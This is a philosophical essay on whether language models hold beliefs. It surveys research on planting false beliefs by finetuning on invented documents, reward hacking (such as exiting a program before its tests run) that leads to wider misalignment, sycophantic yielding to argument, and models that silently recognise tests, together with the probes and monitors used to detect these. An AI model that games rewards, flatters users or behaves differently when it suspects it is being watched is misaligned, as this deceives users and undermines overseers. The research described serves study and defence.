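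The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that a single interlocutor persists throughout a conversation with an LLM. He imagines a doctor who tells patients that they will have "the same doctor" at every appointment, because each new doctor will read a full transcript of the last visit. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that, to match the LLM case, the doctors would also need identical brains and histories of experience, which makes it less obvious that the patient is wrong to think of them as the same. Belief may not require a persisting individual, however. If every doctor at a clinic reads the notes and avoids giving a patient penicillin, she can reasonably say that the clinic knows about her allergy, even if no doctor has treated her twice.

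Sometimes a company's software switches models in the middle of a conversation. Chalmers counts the thread as continuing, while Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind takes over, because the new model must read the transcript and build its own internal states. In one of their examples, a user asks a model for a line that rhymes with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model plans to end its line with "rabbit" before it starts writing. A replacement model taking over partway through might end the line with "habit" instead. In Priya's conversation, though, the new model would still send the plumber to the flowerpot. A dispositionalist can say that the belief about the key survives the switch, even though the intention to end the line with "rabbit" doesn't.

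Beckmann and Butlin also take the character seriously as a candidate. If Priya's conversation drifts until the assistant gives way to a character with different values, they suggest that one mind may have replaced another. The new character would still know where the key is, because it could draw on the same conversation. They admit that it is awkward for a new mind to begin with access to another's beliefs and intentions. A persona that spans conversations has the opposite problem. It helps explain why Priya and Tom get the same polite refusals, but it would have to hold two beliefs about the key that it can't compare unless someone copies one conversation into the other.

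The best candidate for the believer therefore seems to depend on the belief. For the belief about the key, it is the conversation. For a general fact about cobalt, the model's dispositional profile may be stable enough. Values such as helpfulness fit the character better than the weights, since the same weights can also produce a villain. This variation is less strange on a dispositional account than on one that looks for a single inner owner of every belief, but it adds to the worry that the account is too generous, because if each conversation is a believer, a popular chatbot produces millions of new believers a day.

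### What degrees of belief-likeness can settle

Shevlin suggests that belief varies along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in reasoning, and how much feeling goes with it. On this view, a thermostat rates close to zero on every dimension, and a chess computer rates well only within its game. Calling these very weak cases of belief answers the objection, because nobody has to count a thermostat as a believer just because it shares one tendency with people who are cold.

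Treating belief as a matter of degree doesn't solve the other problems. The actor can closely match the outward pattern for two hours, but her behavior and feelings the rest of the time exclude her. Priya's conversation matches a believer about the key fairly well, at least in what it writes, so grading won't reduce the number of believers much. It does let us add that each one exists only briefly and may feel nothing. Some questions also need a yes or no. If Priya's chatbot tells her that the key is in the drawer, she may want to know whether it lied, and "it believed otherwise to some degree" only partly answers that.

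Block's machine is the hardest case for this reply, because with a large enough table it matches the verbal pattern as closely as any human does. A dispositionalist who counts only verbal behaviour must say that the machine clearly has beliefs. Those who find that absurd have to require experience, action in the world or some inner organisation as well, and each of these requirements makes it harder for a chatbot to count as a believer.

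## Testing what a language model believes by what it does

Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a language model believes that water boils at a lower temperature up a mountain. A correct answer to a direct question would tell her little, because the model may have memorised the sentence or guessed. A dispositional account gives her more to look for. She can reword the question or ask it in French. She can ask the model to adapt a pasta recipe for a ski lodge, without mentioning boiling points, and see whether it lengthens the cooking time. She can ask why climbers carry pressure cookers. She can then see whether the model keeps its answer when she asks only "Are you sure?" but reconsiders when she later cites a conflicting thermometer reading from the lodge. Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*, which leave feeling aside, require much the same observations.

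### Agreement across questions

Repeating a question helps rule out random guessing. A model that picks at random between two answers has only a 1 in 16 chance of giving the same answer five times in a row. But a model might always guess the same answer because it sounds likelier, as many people guess that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Asking a related question, such as where the Australian parliament meets, would reveal more than asking for the capital again.

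Smolin and Wilder, who used some of a model's answers to predict the others, varied the task as well as the wording. They used 500 patients who might have chronic kidney disease, 500 cases from games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf, and 500 pairs of conditions from social science experiments. For each case they gave the model 16 different instructions. Some asked how likely it was that the patient had the disease, while others asked whether to test her or offered a bet. Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number *z*, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For yes-or-no decisions they used the formula

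*log-odds of saying yes = a + b × log-odds of z.*

The constant *b* measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief. Together, *a* and *b* determine how high *z* must be for "yes" to be the more likely answer.

A model's answers should be consistent with each other. A bet on disease at 2 to 1 wins $2 or loses $1, so it is worth taking if 2*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* is above 1/3. A model that puts the chance of disease at 60 per cent and turns down this bet is inconsistent. The most capable models were inconsistent much less often than the weaker ones. For the best models, predictions based on *z* put two cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Allowing two hidden numbers for each case instead of one made no detectable difference. If these models had been like Juliet, with one opinion for discussion and another for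 decisions, the second number should have helped.

A spreadsheet that calculated each patient's risk and compared it with a threshold would also pass the kidney test. Wilder accepts in a blog post that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and asks for behaviour that is predictable in the way a rational agent's is. The spreadsheet may meet that standard too, but only for decisions about kidneys. The best models did well in three unrelated areas, and the formula's predictions still worked in an area Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting it. This is better evidence of belief than consistency on one topic, although every task concerned a single yes-or-no question and supplied the relevant information.

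A model's opinions should also fit together before and after it receives evidence. Suppose it gives a patient a 20 per cent chance of having a disease, and says that a test is positive for 90 per cent of people who have it and 10 per cent of people who don't. By Bayes's rule, a positive result should raise the chance to

*(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.*

If the model says 85 per cent instead, its probabilities conflict. Chen, Jörke and colleagues measured such departures from Bayes's rule in *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, a study published by Apple. Some ways of having a model take in evidence led to nearly perfect updates, while others led it to use a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rule of thumb often gave better results on the task. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the models' probabilities didn't describe the world correctly, so exact calculation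 from them led to worse answers. In the example, 85 per cent could be closer to the truth if the test is better than the model said, so an incoherent model may still be right about the patient while misjudging the test.

A model's statements about its own reasons are a less reliable guide. Researchers can have a model make many choices between pairs of options, infer which feature most influences its choices, and compare this with the feature the model says mattered most. The choices are regular enough to predict, but the stated reasons match the inferred ones only part of the time. People are often wrong about their reasons too. A mismatch is a reason to doubt that the model has a true belief about *why* it chose an option, but not to doubt that it has beliefs about the options.

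### Planting a false belief

Models learn ordinary facts from the words of people who believed them, so researchers have more control if they make up a false claim, teach it to a model and see how far it spreads. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 claims, taught one at a time to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
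| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training data ended | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the training data ended | 5 | The Assad regime crushed an uprising in Syria in December 2024 |

The researchers compared three ways of planting a claim. The first was a prompt placed before the conversation. Claude wrote 20 persuasive versions, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. The second was to edit the weights directly with AlphaEdit, which finds a layer of the network that seems to hold a fact and changes it so that, for example, the model links baking a cake with 450°F instead of 350°F. The third was to finetune the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, mixed with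 40,000 ordinary web pages. The invented documents for each claim totaled about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words).

The finetuned models usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to start answering in line with a claim. The success of finetuning depended heavily on the probability the original model gave the claim, which explained roughly 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most measures. This probability in effect reflects how entrenched the model's real knowledge was, and finetuning changed its view of a recent vote much more easily than its view of gravity.

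### Using the claim unprompted

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would use a learned claim in related tasks that didn't mention it. A model that had learned the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. The researchers used another language model to judge whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and they left out ambiguous answers.

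Prompted and finetuned models used most of the claims in such tasks, but models with edited weights generally did not. One model was finetuned on the invented claim that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to estimate the tuition income of graduate courses in psychology and finance, it cited this supposed discovery as a reason the courses had multiplied. The finetuned models' answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean also agreed with the claims, although all the invented documents were in English.

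A model finetuned on 40,000 paraphrases of one story answered direct questions about as well as a model finetuned on 40,000 varied documents, but it used the claim less in indirect tasks. Direct questions alone would not have revealed this difference.

A model can also bring up a claim where it isn't relevant. With simpler versions of the finetuning, a model that had learned a false story about a drug called Relyvrio brought up the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. A person who did this would seem preoccupied with the drug rather than especially sure about it. When the researchers asked models to name true or false information they had recently learned, the models named the planted topic about equally often in both cases. This suggests that part of the effect came from the topic's prominence rather than from belief. Mixing in ordinary web pages and marking the invented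 documents with a special tag reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

### Holding on under pressure

Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment, but Slocum and colleagues taught models that it had passed, one through a prompt and another through finetuning. They then told the models that they had just received false training and should answer from common sense. The prompted model gave the correct result, but the finetuned model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52 per cent to 48. When the researchers asked the finetuned model to find the error in a passage making the same claim, it disputed a detail of the abortion ban and did not correct the result. It also held its position through a four-turn debate with another model, explaining away each objection.

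Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases. Both Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 are now old, and current models often reason for much longer. But in models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights, planting claims worked at least as well in the larger ones, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to work less well in more capable models.

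The finetuned model might only have been pretending, like the actor who says that the wine is poisoned. To check, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true, and it kept up the pretence well on direct questions. They then described situations in which a false answer would cause real harm, which would lead an actor to stop pretending. When the claim was subtle or concerned an event before the training data ended, the pretending model dropped the falsehood much more often than the finetuned one.

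A believer should respond to evidence, but search results swayed these models too easily. When a simulated web search gave the true account, the finetuned models largely gave up the planted claim. But when the search supported the falsehood, the original model abandoned the truth it had known about as readily for most kinds of claim, so it seems to have deferred to the search whether the result was true or false. A person who read on a respectable website that gravity follows an inverse-cube law would be more likely to doubt the website than to change their mind about gravity.

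The models were even less discriminating during training. The researchers began each document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The original model could recognise the notice when asked about it, but finetuning on the documents planted every kind of claim except the egregious ones about as well as it had without the notice. Mandelbaum thinks that people likewise believe a claim before they reject it, but the models showed little sign of having stored any rejection of the more plausible claims.

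### Two laws of gravity

The claim about gravity produced an in-between case. Newton's law makes the force between two bodies proportional to 1/*r*², where *r* is the distance between them, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the force. Under the planted inverse-cube law, 1/*r*³, it leaves an eighth. Slocum and colleagues report that the finetuned model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems. The claim also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when they asked it to criticise a text that stated the inverse-cube law, it could correctly say that the law was false.

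| Situation | What the model does | Which law this fits |
|---|---|---|
| A student asks for help with a physics problem | Calculates with 1/*r*³ | The planted law |
| Someone asks about finding distant planets | Lets the planted law affect its estimate | The planted law |
| An editor asks what is wrong with a text | Can identify 1/*r*³ as the error | Newton's law |

A middling credence would describe this model badly, because a model that thought the two laws about equally likely should express doubt to both the student and the editor. Simply saying that it believes the inverse-cube law would warn the student but wrongly deter the editor. Ellen, who states a false rule about Spanish nouns but handles the exceptions correctly when she speaks, has roughly the opposite mixture of dispositions.

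As with Ellen, reflection could help. For the egregious claims, asking a model to criticise its own answer substantially reduced its agreement with the falsehood. Telling the model that another model had written the answer sometimes reduced that agreement further. The model had enough information to correct itself but usually didn't until it was asked for criticism.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar gap between information and action in agents that moved around simple grid worlds described in text. The researchers estimated what each agent took its situation to be, both by asking it and by examining its activations, and this information was often more reliable than the agent's moves. Such an agent might report that the exit is to the east and then go north, like Ben on his way to the closed bridge. On a dispositional account,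 regular wrong moves with no excuse would count against the belief much more than an occasional slip.

### What "belief depth" combines

Slocum and colleagues use the term *belief depth* for how far a planted claim behaves like genuine knowledge. They assess it by generality, robustness and internal representation. On a dispositional account, generality mainly measures how close the model's state is to a paradigmatic belief, because a model that applies a claim in more ways has more of the dispositions typical of believing it. Robustness mostly measures how entrenched the belief is. A belief can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a person gives up the belief about beer as soon as they see the empty shelf.

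The same instruction can measure different things in different models. If the prompted model changes its answer when told to say what it really thinks, it was probably performing, which is evidence about closeness. For the finetuned model, the statement that it had received false training was true. A careful person who heard this from a reliable source would become less sure of what she had learned recently. When the model's answers don't change, this shows that its belief is entrenched, but it doesn't make the belief a clearer case of believing.

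The internal measure can disagree with both. The researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations for 200 true and false statements about everyday categories, for example that a certain airline was a company, and then applied it to the planted claims. In both prompted and finetuned models, the probe tended to classify all but the most egregious planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Yet the prompted models abandoned their claims under pressure, a disagreement that a single score for depth would hide.

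In a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not planted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed all the false events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before. Even when the probe identified a falsehood, the model may not have disbelieved it. The invented documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

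### Effects on later learning

A belief can also change what someone learns from new experience, which these tests don't measure. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied this using a claim about *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward in training by exploiting a flaw in the task, for example by making a program exit before any of its tests can run. Models that learn to do this can begin to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as cooperating with malicious users. Developers can prevent much of this misbehavior by telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable in this case. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether a model that already believed this would still need to be told.

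The researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to expose flaws. The model passed tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues by endorsing the claim, applying it in related situations, defending it in debate and approving of its own hacks. Next, they trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that training rewarded cheating. It became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. Its average misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across separate training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. When the researchers instead told a model during training, as an instruction, that reward hacking was useful in this way, it misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to cheat.

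This doesn't show that the finetuned model lacked the belief. If someone sincerely thought that bluffing at poker was compatible with honesty, played every night for a year, and became more deceitful at home, we wouldn't conclude that she had never held that opinion. But the contrast with the instruction is harder to dismiss, since much the same message protected the model when it was in the text the model was reading, but not when the model had only learned it beforehand. In another experiment, documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical stances did steer later training as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that finetuning can add a new association more reliably than it can override an old one. Their planted belief passed all the tests of what the model said and did at the time, but it lacked a disposition that matters to developers.

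### Arguing a model out of arithmetic

People hold some beliefs that almost nothing could shake. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for something similar in language models. They call a belief *core* if many other beliefs depend on it. A belief can be held with great confidence without being core. A woman may be certain of her shoe size, but if she were wrong, she would have to revise very few other beliefs. If 2 + 2 were not 4, she would have to rethink all counting and measurement.

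They tried to talk models into five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was faked, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5. They offered no evidence on any of these subjects. In some challenges, they pointed out that a model has only its training data and can't check it. In others, they appealed to friendship, turned the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticised its style of arguing. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or explicitly suspended judgement about the truth, but not if it only admitted that it wasn't certain.

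All eight models from the October 2025 round gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Sokol and colleagues tested the models' eight successors in February 2026. In a March supplement, they reported that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had resisted in all five domains, with GPT-5.2 holding out for 65 turns in total, or 13 for each falsehood. In the October 2026 version, however, they report that every model eventually gave way. The resistant models yielded only to the later challenges in a sequence of 20, so the researchers probably pressed harder after the first results. They argued that a model that can't verify its own reasoning can't justify rejecting any particular claim. When some models still resisted, they described the pattern in the model's replies instead of answering them.

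Every model could therefore be talked out of something, but the study doesn't measure how easily. The study counted a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in at least one of five conversations. Over 20 turns, that makes 100 answers for each falsehood. If a model gave way at random in 1 per cent of its answers, it would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of doing so at least once. Real answers aren't independent, because each turn builds on the last, and some models recovered. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, declared that evolution was false, then took it back when the researchers demanded that it say so again.

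Giving way to an argument can be a sign of openness to reasons, and holding on to a belief isn't always better, as with a dog that keeps barking at an empty tree. A philosophy student who can't refute the argument that she might be dreaming may suspend judgement about whether she has hands. The sceptical argument works equally well against every claim about the world, so while it might justify suspending judgement about whether the Earth is round, it can't justify concluding that the Earth is flat. Sokol and colleagues count both responses as giving way and don't report how often each occurred, so we can't tell from the study how much of the yielding was a reasonable response to the argument.

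A model may endorse a claim without believing it. The philosophy student puts on her gloves after the seminar, so nobody thinks she has really stopped believing she has hands. After agreeing that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o described horizons as edges and the sun as a lamp moving across a ceiling. This might be a change of belief within the conversation or a story told to please the user. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that a model openly presented as hypothetical, but couldn't detect pretence that the model didn't announce. A better test would be to ask the same model, later in the same conversation, to plan a flight from Santiago to Sydney. If it sent the plane over the southern Pacific as usual, it would still have an important part of the pattern that goes with believing the Earth is round.

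The researchers also gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality, and under pressure it withdrew its commitment to the Moon landing. It said that it had no justified credence but would give 50 per cent if it had to name a number. Having no credence differs from thinking the landing as likely as not, and someone who took the number at face value would expect the model to bet on the landing at even odds. Sokol and colleagues argue that people with genuine core beliefs would keep them through such a change of manner. They may be right, but an employee whose manager has told her to be agreeable will also say things to customers that she doesn't believe.

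The researchers didn't put people through the same conversations. They predict that people would more often say something like "I can't answer you, but 2 + 2 is still 4", which no model said at the point of yielding. They also expect that people who gave way would do so by different routes, while the models kept failing in the same places. If people yielded just as often, yielding would be poor evidence that models lack core beliefs. If people yielded less often, that might only be because they are less obliging. People can walk away from a stranger who keeps insisting that 2 + 2 = 5, while developers train chatbots to keep helping. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it was ending one of these conversations. A fair comparison would require paying the human participants to stay to the end, then asking both them and the models to split a restaurant bill.

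## What evidence from inside a model adds

When GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat and began describing horizons as edges, its words couldn't show whether it had changed its mind or was playing along. More questions would have helped, but nobody can ask every possible question. Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They can read or change any of these numbers and rerun the same conversation from the start, which nobody can do with a human brain.

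How much evidence from inside a model reveals about belief depends on what belief is. For a representationalist, an inner state of the right kind could be the belief itself, while a dispositionalist would treat it only as evidence about how the system would behave in untested conditions. Similarly, a chemist who knows a crystal's structure can predict that it would dissolve in water without testing it. An interpretivist can also use inner states as evidence, to choose between interpretations that fit the behaviour so far.

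We also have a practical reason to look inside a model. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee that an AI system will report its beliefs honestly, even if the feedback is always correct.

### Four standards for an inner belief

A linear probe can often find a difference between a model's activations for true sentences and for false ones, but this difference may have little to do with belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for deciding whether it reflects belief. They look for an internal representation that marks a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a level of confidence, and that helps determine what the model writes.

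*Accuracy* means the marks are mostly right on topics where the model ought to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to help explain why language models perform so well, and marks that were usually wrong couldn't do that. Individual marks can still be wrong. Once a probe has proved accurate on settled facts, researchers can use it to look for false beliefs, as Slocum and colleagues did with planted claims.

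*Coherence* means that the marks are consistent with one another. A model that marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and "the cup is not to the right of the dog" as false. It should also mark combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", consistently with their parts.

A state has *uniformity* if the same way of reading the marks works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for our convenience. A model might track truth differently for each subject. It would still have beliefs in some sense, but we would need a new method to read its beliefs about each new subject.

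*Use* means that the model relies on the marks when it produces text. Researchers can test this by changing a mark. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella, not a newspaper. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that mark. Any large edit might damage the model, so they should also try an edit of the same size in a random direction for comparison.

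A state can meet one standard for belief and fail another. A state that represents what is true in an invented world, for example, could be perfectly coherent but mostly wrong about the real one. *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025) describes a real state that researchers could read but that failed at least one test of use, because moving a model's activations along a "belief" direction left its final solutions unchanged. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), by contrast, moving activations along a belief direction changed whether a model took back its answer. A single state could produce both results, just as a student's opinion of her answer may determine whether she crosses it out even though it didn't help her work it out.

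A model can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, just as it can fit a dispositional stereotype more or less closely. Herrmann and Levinstein leave out stability over time, which Schwitzgebel requires for belief*, because they think it is less clear what stability to expect of a model.

### Why early truth probes failed

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed these standards after showing that two early methods for reading beliefs didn't work. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes on labelled sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The probes did well on new sentences of the same kind, but the datasets contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 (guessing would score about 50), even when the probes had been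 trained on other negated sentences.

One possible explanation is that the probes partly detected how well the words in a sentence go together. "Paris", "capital" and "France" go together as well in "Paris is not the capital of France" as in "Paris is the capital of France". A probe that detected only this, and classified 90 per cent of the plain sentences correctly, would classify only 10 per cent of their negations correctly. The real probes did better than that on the negations, so they may have detected other things too.

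The other method, which Burns and colleagues published in 2022, doesn't need labels. Roughly, it looks for a signal *p* between 0 and 1 such that

*p(sentence) + p(negation) ≈ 1,*

with neither value close to 1/2. This treats coherence as if it were enough for belief, but the mark for an invented world would satisfy the equation too. So, more or less, would a signal for what most Westerners believe. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method was also fragile.

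Later researchers have explained part of the problem. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi 2026) reports on probes trained separately at every layer, or successive stage of processing, in four small models. In the 32-layer model described most fully, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" classified similar sentences almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, they labelled almost all true negated sentences false and almost all false ones true. By the middle layers, the probes classified both affirmative and negated sentences well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early layers have not yet computed whether a sentence is true, and that probes there mostly detect whether it contains a "not". This may not fully explain the original failure, because Herrmann and Levinstein looked at late layers of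 a different model.

Other limits remain. Probes can detect the truth of "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" only in later layers, and they generalise less well to statements that take more steps to check. Even telling a model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the direction that separates true statements from false ones.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on one kind of truth transferred well to most others, including definitions, logic and ethics. They failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model gives the answer the user wants to hear. Training one probe on all the kinds together restored good results, so the models seem to have a common direction that a narrower sample misses. The failure matters for cases like GPT-4o and the flat Earth, because a probe trained only on ordinary facts might have been least reliable if the model was humouring the researchers.

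### A test of all four standards

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four standards. They trained probes on the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and on the output of individual *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier words to later ones.

Large models did well on accuracy. They also met the standard of use, since steering their activations along a probe's direction reliably changed what they did next. Their coherence was only moderate. Uniformity depended on the probe's training data, with varied data producing directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads.

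Mendozza and Søgaard think these results support attributing beliefs to language models on some standard accounts, including *minimal functionalism*, which presumably requires only a few of a belief's typical causes and effects. A state that responds to whether a sentence is true and affects what the model does has some of those causes and effects. Moderate coherence needn't rule out belief, since people aren't perfectly coherent either.

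On a more demanding account of belief, it matters how much of the model's behaviour the steering changes. Suppose researchers push the mark for "water boils at a lower temperature up a mountain" towards "false", and the model then says "false" when asked. They may have changed only its verdict on that sentence. If the model also stops lengthening the cooking time in a recipe for a ski lodge, and can no longer explain why climbers carry pressure cookers, the state does much of what a belief does. The changed recipe should interest dispositionalists because it shows how far the pattern extends, and representationalists because it shows that the representation is available for reasoning.

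### From representing the world to acting on it

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat inner representations and dispositions to act as separate requirements for belief. They are confident that language models meet the first. Philosophers have variously proposed that, to represent something, an inner state must carry information about it, help cause behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, or result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy all five conditions, with training as the process of selection.

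One of their main examples is a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. Yet probes of the model's activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, or about one square per board.

An internal representation of the board isn't enough for belief and desire, because the same representation would help both a player who wanted to win and a parent who wanted to lose to a child without being obvious about it. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask whether a chatbot's output is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it. They think the way language models play games suggests the kind of planning that belief and desire require, but doesn't settle the question. For this reason they are tentative about whether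 the models have beliefs, though they have few doubts about the representations.

Smolin and Wilder have since reduced the doubt about stability by showing that a single degree of belief predicts most of a capable model's decisions about a case. But their instructions often supplied the goal, for example by stating how much worse it was to miss a case of kidney disease than to order an unnecessary test. The result therefore shows that these models apply their information consistently once they have a goal, but not that they have stable goals of their own. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief shifts as it reasons, so a probe reading from the start of its reasoning may not match the belief behind its final answer.

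### Starting with behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers are wrong to begin with inner states. A probe can sort inner states only into categories its makers choose. In the Othello model, results differed greatly depending on whether researchers classified the squares by colour or by player. Probes for truth face the same problem, because "experts widely believe this" fits nearly all the same training labels as "this is true".

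Their main worry is that a probe can't be used to distinguish belief from other states that work in similar ways. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished believing something from *accepting* it for a practical purpose. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, build her arguments on it and keep them consistent, without believing it. We could test whether she believes it by changing what is at stake, perhaps by asking whether she would let him look after her savings. If she believes he is innocent, her opinion should change with new evidence but not with the size of her savings. An inner state that guided a model's answers and fitted with its other states might be either belief or acceptance, and a probe's "true" or "false" reading in one setting can't show which.

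A probe could also miss some of a model's beliefs if different beliefs are active in different contexts, just as someone who examined David Lewis just once might have found only some of his contradictory beliefs about the street and the railway.

Friedman and Duede propose studying a model's behaviour across many realistic settings that vary in evidence and stakes, using probes as part of that work. They compare this to neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody can understand the brain without studying behaviour.

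These objections are strong against a probe that researchers have tried in only one setting, but weaker against probing in general, since researchers could run the same probe while changing the stakes. If a model argued that a client was innocent while the probe kept classifying "he is innocent" as false, that would be some evidence that the model accepted the claim without believing it. Friedman and Duede reply that designing suitable data for such a probe would be a research project in itself. But studying behaviour is also difficult, since a model may act differently if it recognises a test.

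### Translating activity into words

Researchers can use a truth probe to find out whether a model has recognised a test only if they think to check for that. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed a more open-ended method at Anthropic, which they describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of the model they want to study to describe an activation in ordinary words, and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to preserve information about the original.

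The researchers used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. The descriptions suggested that Claude sometimes took itself to be in a test and didn't say so. Training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, and a description could contain an invented detail and still produce numbers close to the originals. The researchers therefore checked their findings in other ways, such as by varying the prompt. This check matters most to a dispositionalist, because if Claude behaves differently once researchers remove the signs of a test, the description has led them to a disposition they would otherwise have missed.

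Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why this kind of evidence is becoming more important to Anthropic. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only what it writes may miss more. Lindsey's team used to aim mainly to understand fully how neural networks work, but now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving practical, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

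### When a probe and behaviour disagree

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, nearly produced a direct conflict between the two kinds of evidence. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures and tested it on false claims that each figure would have accepted. For Darwin, one such claim was that light waves travel through a substance called the luminiferous aether. The researchers presented a claim as the model's own statement and then challenged it. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

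In the most thorough method of character training tested, the model learned from a written account of the figure's outlook and from descriptions of itself in character. It then defended the false claims 62 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 70 per cent of the time. The probe's score for these claims rose by only 0.12, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Models trained only on 300 sample answers in character defended the claims 14 per cent of the time, and their scores rose by 0.05.

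The researchers also tested models that harmful training had made broadly malicious. These models defended false claims 56 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the character-trained models. But the probe's score for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, more than twice the rise in the character-trained models. The comparison is rough because the two groups were tested on different claims, but it suggests that similar behaviour can accompany different internal changes.

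The evidence on both sides of the conflict is imperfect. The character-trained models were still instructed to play the figure when the researchers tested them, so they resembled an actor during a performance. The probe also didn't clearly classify the claims as false. In the models that learned from sample answers, the claims scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims that the figure would have accepted and that are still true. Ideas that many people once believed may score higher because they are familiar from old texts. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes might track something like this familiarity instead of belief.

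Suppose a model passes every behavioural test anyone has run for believing in the aether, without being told to play a part. It asserts in several languages that the aether exists, uses the claim in calculations, defends it in debate and keeps to it even when a false answer would cause harm. But a probe that has worked well on other subjects classifies the claim as false.

| View | Verdict so far |
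|---|---|
| A representationalist who thinks the probe reads stored beliefs | The model doesn't believe in the aether, whatever it says |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | It may have stored both the claim and its denial, and so believe both |
| Moore and Botterill | The belief is whatever carries the information and produces the behaviour, so the probe may have found the wrong state |
| A dispositionalist who leaves out experience | It very probably believes in the aether, but the probe is a reason to keep testing |
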